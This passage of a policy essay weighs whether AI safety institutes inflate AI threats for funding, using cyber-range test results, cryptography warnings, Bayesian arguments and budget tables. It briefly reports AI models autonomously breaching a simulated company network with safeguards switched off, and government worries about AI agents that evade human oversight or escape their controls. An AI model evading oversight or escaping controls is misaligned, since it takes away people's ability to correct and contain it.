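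Burnham went further than the directors. In the Prime Minister's Office announcement that launched his campaign for an international agreement, he said that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point". Elsewhere in the announcement, he said only that "we could be approaching" one. He also read the directors' hedged conclusion aloud to MPs and told them he didn't wish to be alarmist. If anyone inflated the threat, it was whoever shortened the message for the press release, mainly by leaving out "could".

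### The cyber-range tests

Two days after the letter, the institute published a result that outsiders can judge more easily. A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people or AI models can practise attacks. Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete an earlier range, The Last Ones, which imitated a small, weakly defended company. The institute then built harder ranges, the hardest of which is called Zero Energy.

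*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Zero Energy range took five months to design, build and secure. The institute made it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The simulated company follows many of the practices that security experts recommend. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no weak path deliberately left for the models to find.

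The institute ran three OpenAI models on it. They produced these results:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Besides running familiar hacking tools, the successful models formed and tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen before in its ranges.

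Twelve successes out of twelve is strong evidence, but only about this one network. If the model's true success rate there were below about 78%, it would have less than a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding every time (0.78 to the power of 12 is about 0.05). The runs don't show how many real companies the model could break into. The five hours in Constantin's headline come from a single run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The typical run took roughly three times as long.

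Constantin also mentions a misconfiguration. If the models got in through a mistake by the builders, the network was slightly weaker than the institute intended, though real companies often make such mistakes.

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes "a rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026", and the results support that. The most important limit, which the paper acknowledges, is that the institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results don't reflect performance with safeguards on, as they are for public users.

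Other testers found something similar. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws in real software, including widely used programs, that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. OpenAI had itself rated GPT-6.2 Astra as reaching "Critical", a threshold in its own scheme for dangerous cyber capability. Irregular's business depends on concern about AI security, and OpenAI's rating also advertises the model as powerful. But the rating invites restrictions on what OpenAI sells, so the company had something to lose by giving it.

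The institute's design of the range is good evidence against threat inflation, because someone who wanted a frightening headline would have kept the planted weak path, which makes success more likely. De Zoete wrote that the institute had expected the range to last much longer, and it now has to build another.

The NCSC's bolder response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), says that AI's progress changes the calculation of risk "for all organisations". The NCSC had more evidence than the simulated company Zero Energy, which alone would be a thin basis for a claim about all organisations. A week earlier, it had reported attacks by people who were already using open models. Such models can be run on people's own machines and stripped of safeguards, so abilities that OpenAI keeps behind safeguards today may well reach criminals before long. The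 title is about as strong as the evidence allows, and possibly slightly too strong.

### The cryptography warnings

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's cyber office announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". They said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Yet on the same day the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to encryption that would withstand a quantum computer (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

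A government can consistently say that there is no immediate threat and that people must act immediately, because spies can copy encrypted messages now and read them once someone learns how. The NSA says adversaries are already preparing to do this. Suppose a ministry needs four years to replace its encryption and must keep each message secret for ten years after sending it. A message sent just before the switch must stay secret until 14 years from today, so the ministry is already late if anyone will be able to break the old encryption within that time.

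The statements nevertheless confused a lot of people. Experts in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) objected to the alarm but accepted the advice. They said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still move to the new algorithms quickly.

The NSA's guidance was partly to blame. The agency told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, some of which protect websites and cryptocurrencies, but did not say that anyone had broken them. The methods were already unapproved for national security systems, but a hurried reader could easily have thought they were listed because they had been broken.

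Days before the warning, Anthropic had published research on lattices, the type of mathematics behind some of the new quantum-resistant standards. Anthropic said the results didn't affect today's security in practice, but lowered its long-term confidence in the lattices with extra structure that these standards use. This also made the warning awkward, because the NSA was telling people to hurry towards the new standards and left the lattice-based ones unchanged. Matishak and Martin noted that it wasn't clear whether the agencies' warning referred to this research.

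Outsiders can't judge whether the discoveries justify the warning, because the agencies didn't name the affected systems. Any competent team can check the mathematics of a published attack on a cipher. Anthropic released its lattice research for others to examine, after showing it to outside cryptographers and the American government. Unless the agencies meant that research, the public has little evidence of the discoveries beyond the agencies' word.

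Industry support adds little to the case that the evidence warranted the warning. ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the companies that backed the government's call. AI companies had supplied the discoveries, so some of these supporters may have been vouching for their own work.

No public evidence suggests that the agencies claimed more than they knew. The NSA's timing and its unexplained list made the finding look worse than the three bodies' shared statement did. One sentence saying which methods were on the list for old reasons would have prevented this.

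### Why a motive doesn't settle the matter

Suppose a garage that sells tyres tells a driver that his are worn out. The garage will make money if he believes it, but that doesn't change the depth of the tread, which he can measure with a coin. If he concludes that his tyres must be fine because the garage profits from saying otherwise, he commits the genetic fallacy, which means judging a claim's truth only by its source.

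Critics of AI warnings make the mistake of judging a claim by the motives behind it when they conclude that a danger isn't real because the institute warning about it gets grants. Defenders make the same mistake when they argue that a warning must be right because the institute's staff are sincere.

But the driver would be foolish to ignore the garage's interest in selling tyres. If he can't measure the tread, he has only the garage's word, and its value depends on how often garages call good tyres worn. The garage's motive is therefore relevant to whether he should believe it. Defenders of official warnings also judge a claim by its source when they ask the public to trust people who have seen secret test results. By the same principle, an official's interest in giving a warning can be a reason to doubt it.

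Bayes' rule shows how large the discount should be. Let D mean that the danger is real and W that an official warns of it. Then

P(D | W) = P(D) × P(W | D) / [P(D) × P(W | D) + P(not D) × P(W | not D)]

where P(D | W) is how strongly someone should believe in the danger after hearing the warning. Suppose she starts at 0.30, and officials warn with probability 0.9 when a danger is real. The numbers are invented, but they show what depends on what. In 100 such cases, 30 dangers are real, and officials warn about 27 of them. The question is how many warnings come from the other 70.

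| The warner | Chance of a warning if there is no danger | True warnings | False warnings | Belief after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has nothing at stake | 0.3 | 27 | 21 | 0.56 |
| Gains from warning | 0.7 | 27 | 49 | 0.36 |
| Loses by warning | 0.1 | 27 | 7 | 0.79 |

Self-interest makes the warning much weaker evidence of danger, as critics say, but it doesn't make the warning a reason to worry less. Even the self-interested warning raises belief in the danger a little, from 0.30 to 0.36. It would lower belief only if officials were more likely to warn when a danger was unreal than when it was real.

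The 0.79 is probably too high, because a person who stands to lose by speaking will sometimes keep quiet even when the danger is real. If he speaks up about a real danger only half the time, his warning raises belief to 0.68. That is still much stronger evidence than the institute's word alone, which is why people pay attention when an AI company reports something bad about its own product.

A second warning adds weight only if it has a separate source. If a neutral tester, like the one in the first row, independently agrees with the self-interested official, belief rises from 0.36 to 0.62. If the second body is repeating the first, belief should stay at 0.36. The NCSC reviewed the design of Zero Energy before responding to the results, so the NCSC's alarm counts as only partly separate. Irregular counts for more because it ran its own tests.

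Outside checking can add more to a warning's credibility than a change of motive can. If other people can repeat a test, an official who exaggerates will probably be caught. If that cuts the chance of a false warning to 0.05, belief rises to 0.89, even though he still gains from warning. The institute's motives therefore matter a great deal for its forecast about losing control of AI, which nobody can repeat, and much less for its count of solved runs, which another team with the same models and network could check.

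### The tester also chooses the tests

Critics reasonably reply that an institute's published results can mislead even if nobody there lies or exaggerates, because the institute decides which models to test, which dangers to test for, and which results to announce.

Suppose a harmless model has a 10% chance of producing an alarming result on any one test, by luck or because the test is flawed. A team that runs three tests has a 27% chance of getting at least one alarming result, and a team that runs ten has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If both teams publish only their alarming results, running ten tests instead of three raises the chance of a false warning from roughly the neutral official's 0.3 to nearly the self-interested official's 0.7, even though every published figure is accurate.

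The UK's AI Security Institute also publishes good news. In its trends report, it found that for certain kinds of malicious request, testers needed 40 times as much expert effort to get past the safeguards of one model as those of another released six months earlier. In July 2026, the institute and its American counterpart reported that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, trailed the best American models in cyber capability. Such reports deserve extra weight because a body that benefits from alarm acts against its own interest when it reassures people. But the Kimi result is only partly reassuring, since it also makes American companies look good. Nor can readers tell from the published good news how much went unpublished.

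Developers also influence which models governments can test. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the UK institute. A company can refuse access when it expects an embarrassing result, which would make the published record too mild. Selection can therefore make the record overstate or understate the risk, and the public can't easily tell which.

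Parliament has had trouble getting information from the institute. In a letter published by the UK Parliament in September 2026, a committee chair complained that the institute had left a July request to meet, for an inquiry into AI and work, unconfirmed for almost two months. The date it then offered fell in a recess, when members would be away. An agency that asks for trust based on evidence only it can see should answer such requests promptly, though the delay may only mean that it was busy. The American public is worse off, because the US centre has stopped publishing its test reports.

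Several changes would make a warning harder to dismiss:

- The institute could write down before each round which tests it will run and what would count as alarming, then publish the outcome of every one. If advance publication would let developers train their models for the test, it could leave the plan with an auditor until the results are out.
- It could publish on fixed dates that have nothing to do with the budget, with an exception for emergencies.
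- It could attach probabilities and dates to its forecasts, so that someone can score them later.
- Security-cleared outsiders could examine the secret results and say in public whether the summary matches them.
- Parliament could require developers to provide models for testing and to report serious incidents. Another letter published by the UK Parliament asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still enough, after an incident that involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

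Each of these measures has a drawback. Detailed results can help attackers, fixed dates can delay a useful finding, and reviewers with security clearance may come to think like the people they review. Compulsory access would also give the institute a legal power, one of the gains that critics suspect it of wanting.

A second tester with equal access would probably help most. It could repeat the tests that produced alarming results, run those the institute had neglected, and report good news that the institute had no reason to publicise. It would also compete for the same grant and scarce researchers. Niskanen expected bureaus to resist such a rival, so if the institute's directors asked for one, that would count against his theory.

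## Did money follow the warnings? The budgets of the AI safety institutes

If the UK institute was trying to frighten ministers into giving it more money, it had little success before October 2026. In the Spending Review of June 2025, which set departments' budgets for several years, the government promised it £240 million over four years. That October, DSIT (2025), the science department that ran the institute at the time, published yearly figures of £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. DSIT said in a footnote that this would "maintain current operations".

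Seven of the nine bodies and programmes on the department's list would receive more in 2029–30 than in 2025–26. The exceptions would be the institute and Britain's contribution to European Union programmes. The institute's funding would fall from £66 million to £60 million, which would buy about a sixth less if prices rise by 2% a year.

| Body | Period | Money | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|
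| UK taskforce, then institute | From 2023 | £100 million committed to the taskforce | Over 30, in an early count |
| UK institute | 2025–26 | £66 million | Over 100 |
| UK institute | 2026–27 to 2029–30, as planned in 2025 | £60 million a year | – |
| UK institute | Announced October 2026 | An additional £120 million | – |
| US centre | 2024 | $10 million | – |
| US centre | Fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | – |
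| Australian institute | Four years | A$30 million in total | Still recruiting |

The AI Security Institute roughly tripled its technical staff before it received the extra £120 million. The earlier staff count comes from an old page on its website, and the later one from the annual accounts that DSIT (2026) published in July.

HM Treasury's line on the new money does not specify how many years it has to last. Together with the existing plan of £60 million a year, the institute would have £180 million if it spent all the new money in one year, or £100 million a year if it spread the money over the three years from April 2027. In November, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. That comparison seems to leave out the new money, since £60 million is about $80 million at the exchange rate Hürriyet Daily News used in October.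 At £100 million a year, the British institute would have about 13 times as much as the American centre.

### The British package of October 2026

The Treasury announced most of its AI plans on 24 October, four days before the Budget. On Budget day the chancellor, John Healey, added a unit to deal with AI systems that escape their intended controls, as Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, reported. The lines concerned with safety and security were these:

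| Recipient | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | £100 million for a laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats; £65 million for surveillance and for countermeasures such as medicines |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Testing, research and technical standards |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Using AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure |
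| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | AI agents for cyber defence, including a £25 million fund for British firms |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Detecting AI agents that act outside their controls, and responding to them |
| Public services | £24 million | Cyber security for hospitals, schools and councils |

These add up to £479 million. This is probably the "£500 million" that Burnham's office mentioned when it published the institute's letter a month later, so that funding wasn't a result of the letter either.

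The institute got a quarter of the total. The biosecurity laboratory will also receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, which let it use the companies' models up to a certain value without paying. The credits could be worth twice as much as the government's own £100 million for the laboratory, but they probably cost the companies much less than £200 million to provide, since the price of using a model normally includes a profit. They may also leave the laboratory reliant on two suppliers once the credits run out.

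The arrangement is awkward for a government that wants to judge these companies' products independently, though the credits go to the laboratory, whose job is to look for dangerous organisms. The Treasury did not mention any for the institute.

The same package paid for British AI companies and research. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) lists another £60 million for a fund that invests in British AI firms, £60 million for a scheme that buys research and development from them, £30 million for local partnerships and £18 million for a chip design academy. Another £23 million over three years goes to an institute for the economics of AI, and the government will spend £10 million a year studying how AI affects jobs.

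### How the American centre got its money

The US centre started with less money and a weaker legal position. The Biden administration had set it up through an executive order. In October 2024, Paul Winfree, who had worked on budget policy in Trump's first administration, called it unlawful in National Review because Congress had neither created it nor appropriated money for it. He also objected that it had taken $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, which is meant for upgrading government technology.

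He also wrote that the institute "appears to be benefiting" from $337 million taken from a programme to connect rural homes to the internet. The institute probably received little of that money, since its budget was $10 million.

Winfree had a fair point about accountability, since an agency funded with money meant for something else avoids the usual argument over whether it deserves funding. He was less convincing when he called the institute a regulator, because it tested models with companies' consent and had no power to stop a release. His complaint also fits Niskanen's theory badly. Niskanen's bureau gets its budget by persuading the legislature, but here the White House had found a way around it.

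Congress has since answered part of the complaint by appropriating up to $10 million for the centre for fiscal 2026. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), a House committee then voted unanimously in June for a bill that would write the centre into law. The bill, by the California Republican Jay Obernolte, would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. An authorisation permits spending but doesn't supply money, so Congress would still have to decide each year how much to appropriate.

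Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient". He proposed $100 million a year, ten times what the centre has now, but withdrew the amendment, admitting that nobody could yet know how much the centre needed. He also proposed an amendment to remove a cap on how many technical experts it could hire, and withdrew it for much the same reason.

Obernolte resembles the sponsor in Niskanen's theory, but he proposed the large budget himself, whereas in the theory the bureau does. Roll Call reports no request from the centre. Niskanen later defended his theory by arguing that committees attract members who want more of a service than the whole legislature does, and this fits the case better. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more than $20 million, but he warned against authorising the centre in a way that would hurt the bill's chances later. He presumably expected other members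 of Congress to be less generous.

### Who else asked for more

AI companies also wanted the US centre to have more money. ABC News reports that by August 2026 OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more funding and support. The industry had already lobbied Congress in 2024 to write the institute into law.

A company can have honest reasons to want taxes to fund a better tester. It may want help finding dangerous flaws, or a government test result that reassures its customers. It may also have a less public-spirited reason, which is that supporting a stronger federal centre could help it escape state laws, even if it thinks the risks are small. Obernolte and a Democratic colleague, Lori Trahan, had drafted a broader bill that would both give the centre a legal footing and override many state AI laws.

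Either way, the centre didn't have to scare anyone to win these allies. Obernolte asked for ten times its budget in the same summer that Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing test reports. This suggests the centre wasn't trying to win money with alarming findings.

In Australia, politicians outside the government have also publicly pressed for more funding. Kate Chaney, a member of Parliament, argued for A$100 million a year in *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (Chaney, 2026), published by Pearls and Irritations. She called that amount minor in a federal budget of A$735 billion. Her figure is about 13 times the institute's A$7.5 million a year (A$30 million over four years). She wrote that the UK institute received 16 times more funding and that companies gave it early access to their models as a result.

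The American case makes that explanation doubtful. The US centre has testing agreements with leading developers on a budget much closer to Australia's than to Britain's. Perhaps companies cooperate with the US centre because they are American, and with the British institute because it started early and has skilled staff. Money helps to hire skilled staff, but Australia couldn't count on getting the same access for A$100 million a year.

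AAP's *AI on a budget* reports that Senator David Pocock called the Australian institute's smaller budget out of step with the public's concerns about AI. The minister, Tim Ayres, replied that the institute had received "substantial investment" and would develop over time. Ayres has his own reason to defend the budget, since if he called it too small, he would have to explain why he had not provided more.

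### How well the budget theory does

Niskanen's theory, applied to an AI institute, predicts that warnings will cluster before funding decisions. October 2026 looks like a good example. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers warned on 12 October that failures or misuse of AI could become far more serious. The announcement, which also carried the institute's name, included a promise to examine how to protect essential services from AI systems that evade human oversight. The Treasury announced the £120 million twelve days later.

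The warning probably didn't cause the increase, because governments don't usually put together a package of this size in twelve days. Ministers may well have already agreed on the money and used the warning to explain the spending to the public. That would still be a use of risk framing, but by the people handing out the money.

The timing of the institute's gravest warning also counts against the theory that it issues warnings to get money, because its directors wrote to Burnham a month after the Budget. If a warning just before a Budget counts as a bid for money, and a warning just after it counts as a bid for money in the next one, then no timing could count against the theory.

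The theory also predicts that an institute will ask to grow in every funding round. The £60 million a year agreed in 2025 doesn't look like the result of a successful campaign for growth, but the institute may have asked for far more and been refused. Departments and the Treasury settle most of these arguments in private, so outsiders can't tell whether it did without seeing the original bid.

The nearest thing to a public request for more money came on 3 July 2026. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the institute's argument that lower-budget tests could lead people to underestimate what a model can do, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". "Expensive" here refers mainly to computing power. The argument served the institute's interest in more funding, and its budget rose less than four months later.

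It was also correct, at least for the institute's hardest cyber test. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful attacks on the simulated company took more than 15 hours. If the testers had stopped every run at 15 hours to save money, they would have recorded at least half of the runs as failures and given ministers false reassurance.

Those runs were still very cheap. A typical GPT-6 Astra run cost $429, so £120 million would pay for about 375,000. The institute clearly needs the money for other things, such as the months of work spent building a realistic network. Salaries for technical staff can't account for most of the budget either. Even 150 of them at £145,000 each, near the top of the institute's advertised pay, would cost about £22 million, a third of the 2025–26 total. The rest has to cover computing, grants, policy staff, pensions and much else. All of this may be well spent, but a sponsor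 who knew only the price of a run would know almost nothing about what the institute costs. This is weak evidence for Niskanen's view that bureaus offer a whole programme for a lump sum.

He also expected bureaus to discourage rivals. If the UK institute tried to do this, it didn't succeed, since three-quarters of the October security money went elsewhere, and the new biosecurity laboratory and the agentic unit both work on dangers that the institute studies. But they may become customers for its research instead of competitors, so their creation doesn't prove that the institute doesn't mind competition.

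The budgets are not evidence for or against the prediction that an institute will resist reassuring results. To test it, someone would have to find such a result that threatened a grant and see how the institute handled it.

### Warnings, incidents or a new prime minister

On 27 May 2026, DSIT (2026) told Parliament that the Treasury had given it no additional funding since the 2025 settlement. Britain's decision to add £120 million, or at least the public part of it, therefore came within the next five months. Nearly everything that could explain the increase also happened in those months, which makes the cause hard to identify.

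The Five Eyes agencies issued their warning in June, and AI models got into real systems during security tests over the summer. Burnham became prime minister in July, appointed a new chancellor and broke up the institute's parent department. Computer Weekly reports that Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, asked for reassurance that the institute could keep its momentum during the reorganisation. He thought a new department would need 12 months to get going, which he called an eternity in AI.

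Stan reports that a set of software flaws called PHP2Shell forced government websites across Europe offline in the week before the Treasury's announcement. The outages made cyber spending easier to defend, but they came too late to explain much of the package.

The summer's incidents are probably the best explanation. Hürriyet Daily News said they put governments under pressure to act, and several of the October lines match them closely. The agentic unit, for instance, exists to deal with AI systems outside their intended controls. A new government can explain why Healey wanted something to announce in his first Budget, but not why he chose AI safety.

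Warnings without incidents had achieved much less. The head of MI5 raised the possibility of AI evading human control in October 2025, and two weeks later DSIT published a flat budget for the institute. The institute's alarming results on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 had brought no new money by the end of May. Neither case shows that ministers ignored the warning, because the Treasury had already fixed the budgets for several years and rarely reopens them within weeks. But both cases count against the idea that an AI institute can get money simply by raising the alarm.

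The United States is a partial comparison, since its government faced the same models and incidents. The centre had $10 million in 2024, under a president who stressed the risks, and up to $10 million in fiscal 2026, under one who mostly presented AI as an opportunity. Congress agreed the 2026 money before that summer's incidents, so its next decision will be more informative. A large increase would suggest that incidents affect budgets whoever is in power, while another $10 million would suggest that in Britain the new government mattered more than the incidents.

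### The larger sums for promoting AI

Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the £240 million the institute received in 2025 came out of £2 billion for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme for expanding the use and development of AI. According to Highways Magazine, the £2 billion covers 2026–27 to 2029–30, the same four years as the institute's money. The government therefore planned to spend more than seven times as much on the rest of the plan as on the institute.

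Other pledges were also larger than the institute's. In the same review, the government pledged up to £750 million for a supercomputer at Edinburgh University, according to Pinsent Masons. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, set aside £1.6 billion for AI over four years, according to the government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. In 2026 ministers announced a £2.5 billion package for AI and quantum technologies, which Public Sector Executive's *Chancellor unveils record investment to secure UK’s position as AI world leader* describes as a way to keep leading companies in the country. Adding these sums would overstate the total for AI, because some probably overlap and one also covers quantum technologies.

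Comparing figures within a single year avoids most of that problem. In 2026–27 the institute's planned budget fell by £6 million, while DSIT raised the budget of its digital economy unit by £150 million, two and a half times the institute's whole budget. Most of the increase was for AI computing and investment in British AI companies.

So officials who wanted a share of the AI money would have done better to promise growth than to warn of disaster. Bodies that mainly promised discoveries also got large increases. The government planned to raise the yearly budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds ambitious science, from £184 million to £400 million over four years. In 2024 it had doubled its investment in the Alan Turing Institute with £50 million over five years, according to *Spring Budget puts UK on fast-track to becoming science and technology superpower*.

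But the staff of a safety institute can't choose to run a supercomputer programme instead. Their incentive to warn depends on how much they gain by describing AI as dangerous rather than moderately safe, which spending on other bodies doesn't show.

The October package, by contrast, put almost three times as much into security as into companies, chips, procurement and local partnerships, which got £168 million. HM Treasury still defended the security money partly as a way to promote AI, arguing that it would give investors the confidence to build in Britain and encourage businesses to adopt the technology. Some of the security money also goes directly to British firms through the cyber challenge fund.

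The AI Security Institute also benefits from government spending to promote AI. It says it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of publicly funded computing, which the government is buying mostly for other reasons. The institute's own budget therefore understates the resources it can use. An official there who wanted more computing power could also have supported the government's growth plans instead of warning about AI risk.

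### What three institutes cannot show

The fact that the £120 million increase followed an official warning is almost no evidence that a warning caused it. Official warnings came in April, June, July, October and November 2026, so any date the Treasury picked between May and December would have fallen within about 100 days after at least one of them.

Comparing countries also can't show whether warnings bring in money. Britain's institute has a larger budget than the American one and issues more public warnings. Niskanen would say that it earned its money by raising the alarm. But an institute with more money can run more tests and will have more to report, so the larger budget could just as well explain the warnings. A third possibility is that governments that worry more about AI may both give their institutes more money and let them speak more freely.

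Adding Australia doesn't help much, because its institute was still hiring when critics began comparing its budget with Britain's and had hardly had a chance to warn anyone. With three institutes and at least four possible causes (warnings, incidents, changes of government and lobbying by companies), it is possible to explain every case by any one of the causes.

Older British records would be more useful than evidence from another country. If the government published the institute's funding requests from 2023, 2025 and 2026, with the institute's reasons for them, outsiders could check whether the requests grew faster than its workload. They could also see whether the institute or the chancellor proposed the extra £120 million. If the institute did, that would strengthen Niskanen's case a little, but an honest institute that had just watched several models get out of their tests would probably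 have asked for more money too.

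## Did security agencies gain money or control?

Critics have accused Washington of inflating the danger of AI, and *Loving the Cyber Bomb* (Brito and Watkins, 2011) earlier made the same charge about cyberattacks. Brito and Watkins, who worked at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, used Thrall and Cramer's definition of threat inflation. They accepted that criminals and hostile states endangered computer networks, but argued that nobody had shown the public evidence of a coming catastrophe, and that agencies, contractors and politicians stood to gain if people believed in one.

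### The cyber bomb

Brito and Watkins's strongest evidence concerns how weak the warnings were. An influential commission had noted that outsiders probed Pentagon computers hundreds of thousands of times a day. Brito and Watkins compare this to people trying door handles, which doesn't show whether anyone got in. *Cyber War*, a 2010 bestseller by the former presidential adviser Richard Clarke and Robert Knake, described an attack that could kill several thousand Americans, and linked two past blackouts to hackers or malicious software. A US-Canadian task force had already found that no malicious software contributed to the first, in America in 2003. Investigators traced the second, in Brazil in 2007, to soot and dust on the insulators.

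They also describe who stood to gain. Mike McConnell, a former NSA director, was a vice-president at the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton when he warned in the Washington Post that the country was losing a cyber-war. The Pentagon wanted more than $3.2 billion for cybersecurity in 2012. Communities in 18 states competed to host the headquarters of the military's new Cyber Command, and a city in Louisiana began building an $11 million "cyber fortress" with a moat. The headquarters went to Fort Meade in Maryland, alongside the NSA, and the state's governor expected more than 21,000 jobs.

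This shows that many people benefited and that some of the warnings were poor, but not that the benefit led to the warnings. The 18 states were competing to host Cyber Command, and the military would have built it somewhere even if none of them had wanted it.

Brito and Watkins have a better example in the "missile gap" of around 1960, because two agencies estimated the number of Soviet long-range missiles. The Air Force and its Strategic Air Command put it at between 500 and 1,000, and the CIA put it at 50. The Air Force could use its estimate to argue for taking money from the Army and Navy, while the CIA didn't build missiles. Even during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the Soviets had fewer than 100 and the United States had 2,000. The Air Force, which had money at stake, had overestimated by a factor of at least five, although the CIA may simply have had better analysts.

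*Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, a reply on Princeton University's CITP blog, conceded that contractors had flocked to cybersecurity for the money, but pointed out that researchers had been discussing the problem long before the contractors arrived. It also compared probes of a computer to rattles of a door handle, and argued that someone whose handle rattles thousands of times a day lives in a bad neighbourhood. The point about timing is good, but the comparison is weaker because automated programs probe practically every computer on the internet.

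Events since 2011 have supported Brito and Watkins more than Clarke and Knake, whose book describes a cyberattack that no real one has come close to. But the fear of attacks on power grids had some basis. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours.

Brito and Watkins accepted Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, as a verifiable threat because anyone could examine its code. But they said it showed only that such weapons were possible, not that anyone was likely to use one on a power grid. The UK institute's results on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, are much the same kind of evidence.

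### Securitization

The Danish political scientist Ole Wæver coined the term "securitization" for moving an issue from ordinary politics into the domain of emergency and secrecy. Someone presents the issue as a threat to survival, and if the audience agrees, it accepts measures it would otherwise refuse.

Securitization differs from threat inflation. An official who exaggerates AI's effect on jobs to win a training grant inflates a threat without asking for emergency powers. Another official might describe a dangerous model accurately but ask to keep the test results secret, which is securitization without threat inflation. Securitization changes who makes decisions and who sees the evidence, so a security agency can gain a lot from it without receiving any money.

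Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, made a similar complaint when he renamed the US centre in June 2025, saying that people had for too long used censorship and regulations "under the guise of national security" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). A year later, he used a national security power against an AI company.

### Money for a danger, a weapon or a race

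Defence ministries have received far more money for AI weapons than any institute has received for testing AI. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, such as drones that need little human control. That is more than 1,300 times the US centre's $10 million. Officials asking for that money have to promise that the technology will work, which gives them a reason to play down any suggestion that people can't control it.

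The NSA's AI Security Center is harder to classify. The agency announced it in September 2023 to protect American AI from theft and sabotage and to help the military adopt AI safely. Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, also said the country shouldn't take its lead in AI for granted, so he was describing both a danger and a competition with other countries. The NSA's budget is secret, so outsiders can't tell how much money the center brought the agency.

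Ministers launched Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research in November 2024 with about £8 million, and the justification was similarly mixed. The laboratory studies how AI could threaten national security, but the minister who announced it also spoke of an arms race. The cyber defence funding in Britain's October 2026 package is a clearer example of money provided to address a danger.

The UK institute has also moved closer to the military. In February 2025, when it changed its name, it announced a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research body. Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, warned that officials acting "under the banner of security" might examine AI systems only superficially and approve them before they were ready. She feared that security bodies would understate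 the risks of products they wanted to use, whereas critics of risk framing usually fear that risks will be overstated.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American civilian networks, is the best counterexample to the idea that warnings bring in money. Warning people is a large part of its job, but it lost about a third of its staff in 2025, and the administration later proposed cutting roughly another $700 million. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) lists this "gutting of agencies" as one reason to doubt that the administration can oversee AI. Yet in June 2026 Trump gave CISA a joint role in testing advanced models, so it gained some control over AI after losing staff it would need to exercise that control.

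### April and May 2026: who should test the models?

The contest over American model testing began in the month that Anthropic said its Mythos model was too dangerous to release publicly. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, had just become director of the US centre. The White House removed him after four days, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House did so after realising he had worked at Anthropic. The Defense Department had already declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company wouldn't let the military use its models without restrictions.

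The administration's quarrel with Anthropic, which has little to do with budgets or secrecy, is a more likely explanation than concern that Burns had just left a company he would be testing. That concern is reasonable, but the centre could have kept him away from Anthropic's models.

Under his replacement, Chris Fall, the centre announced new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May, and NIST said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Gold reports in *‘It feels like early COVID’* that the centre deleted the announcement a few days later at the White House's request. The White House said the announcement would conflict with an executive order Trump was planning to sign.

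By then, officials were arguing over what the order should say. The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office under Sean Cairncross, proposed a large AI evaluation centre within the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the spy agencies. Commerce officials objected that this would drive companies away from voluntary cooperation, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. One person called the dispute a "knife fight" in Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku's *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*.

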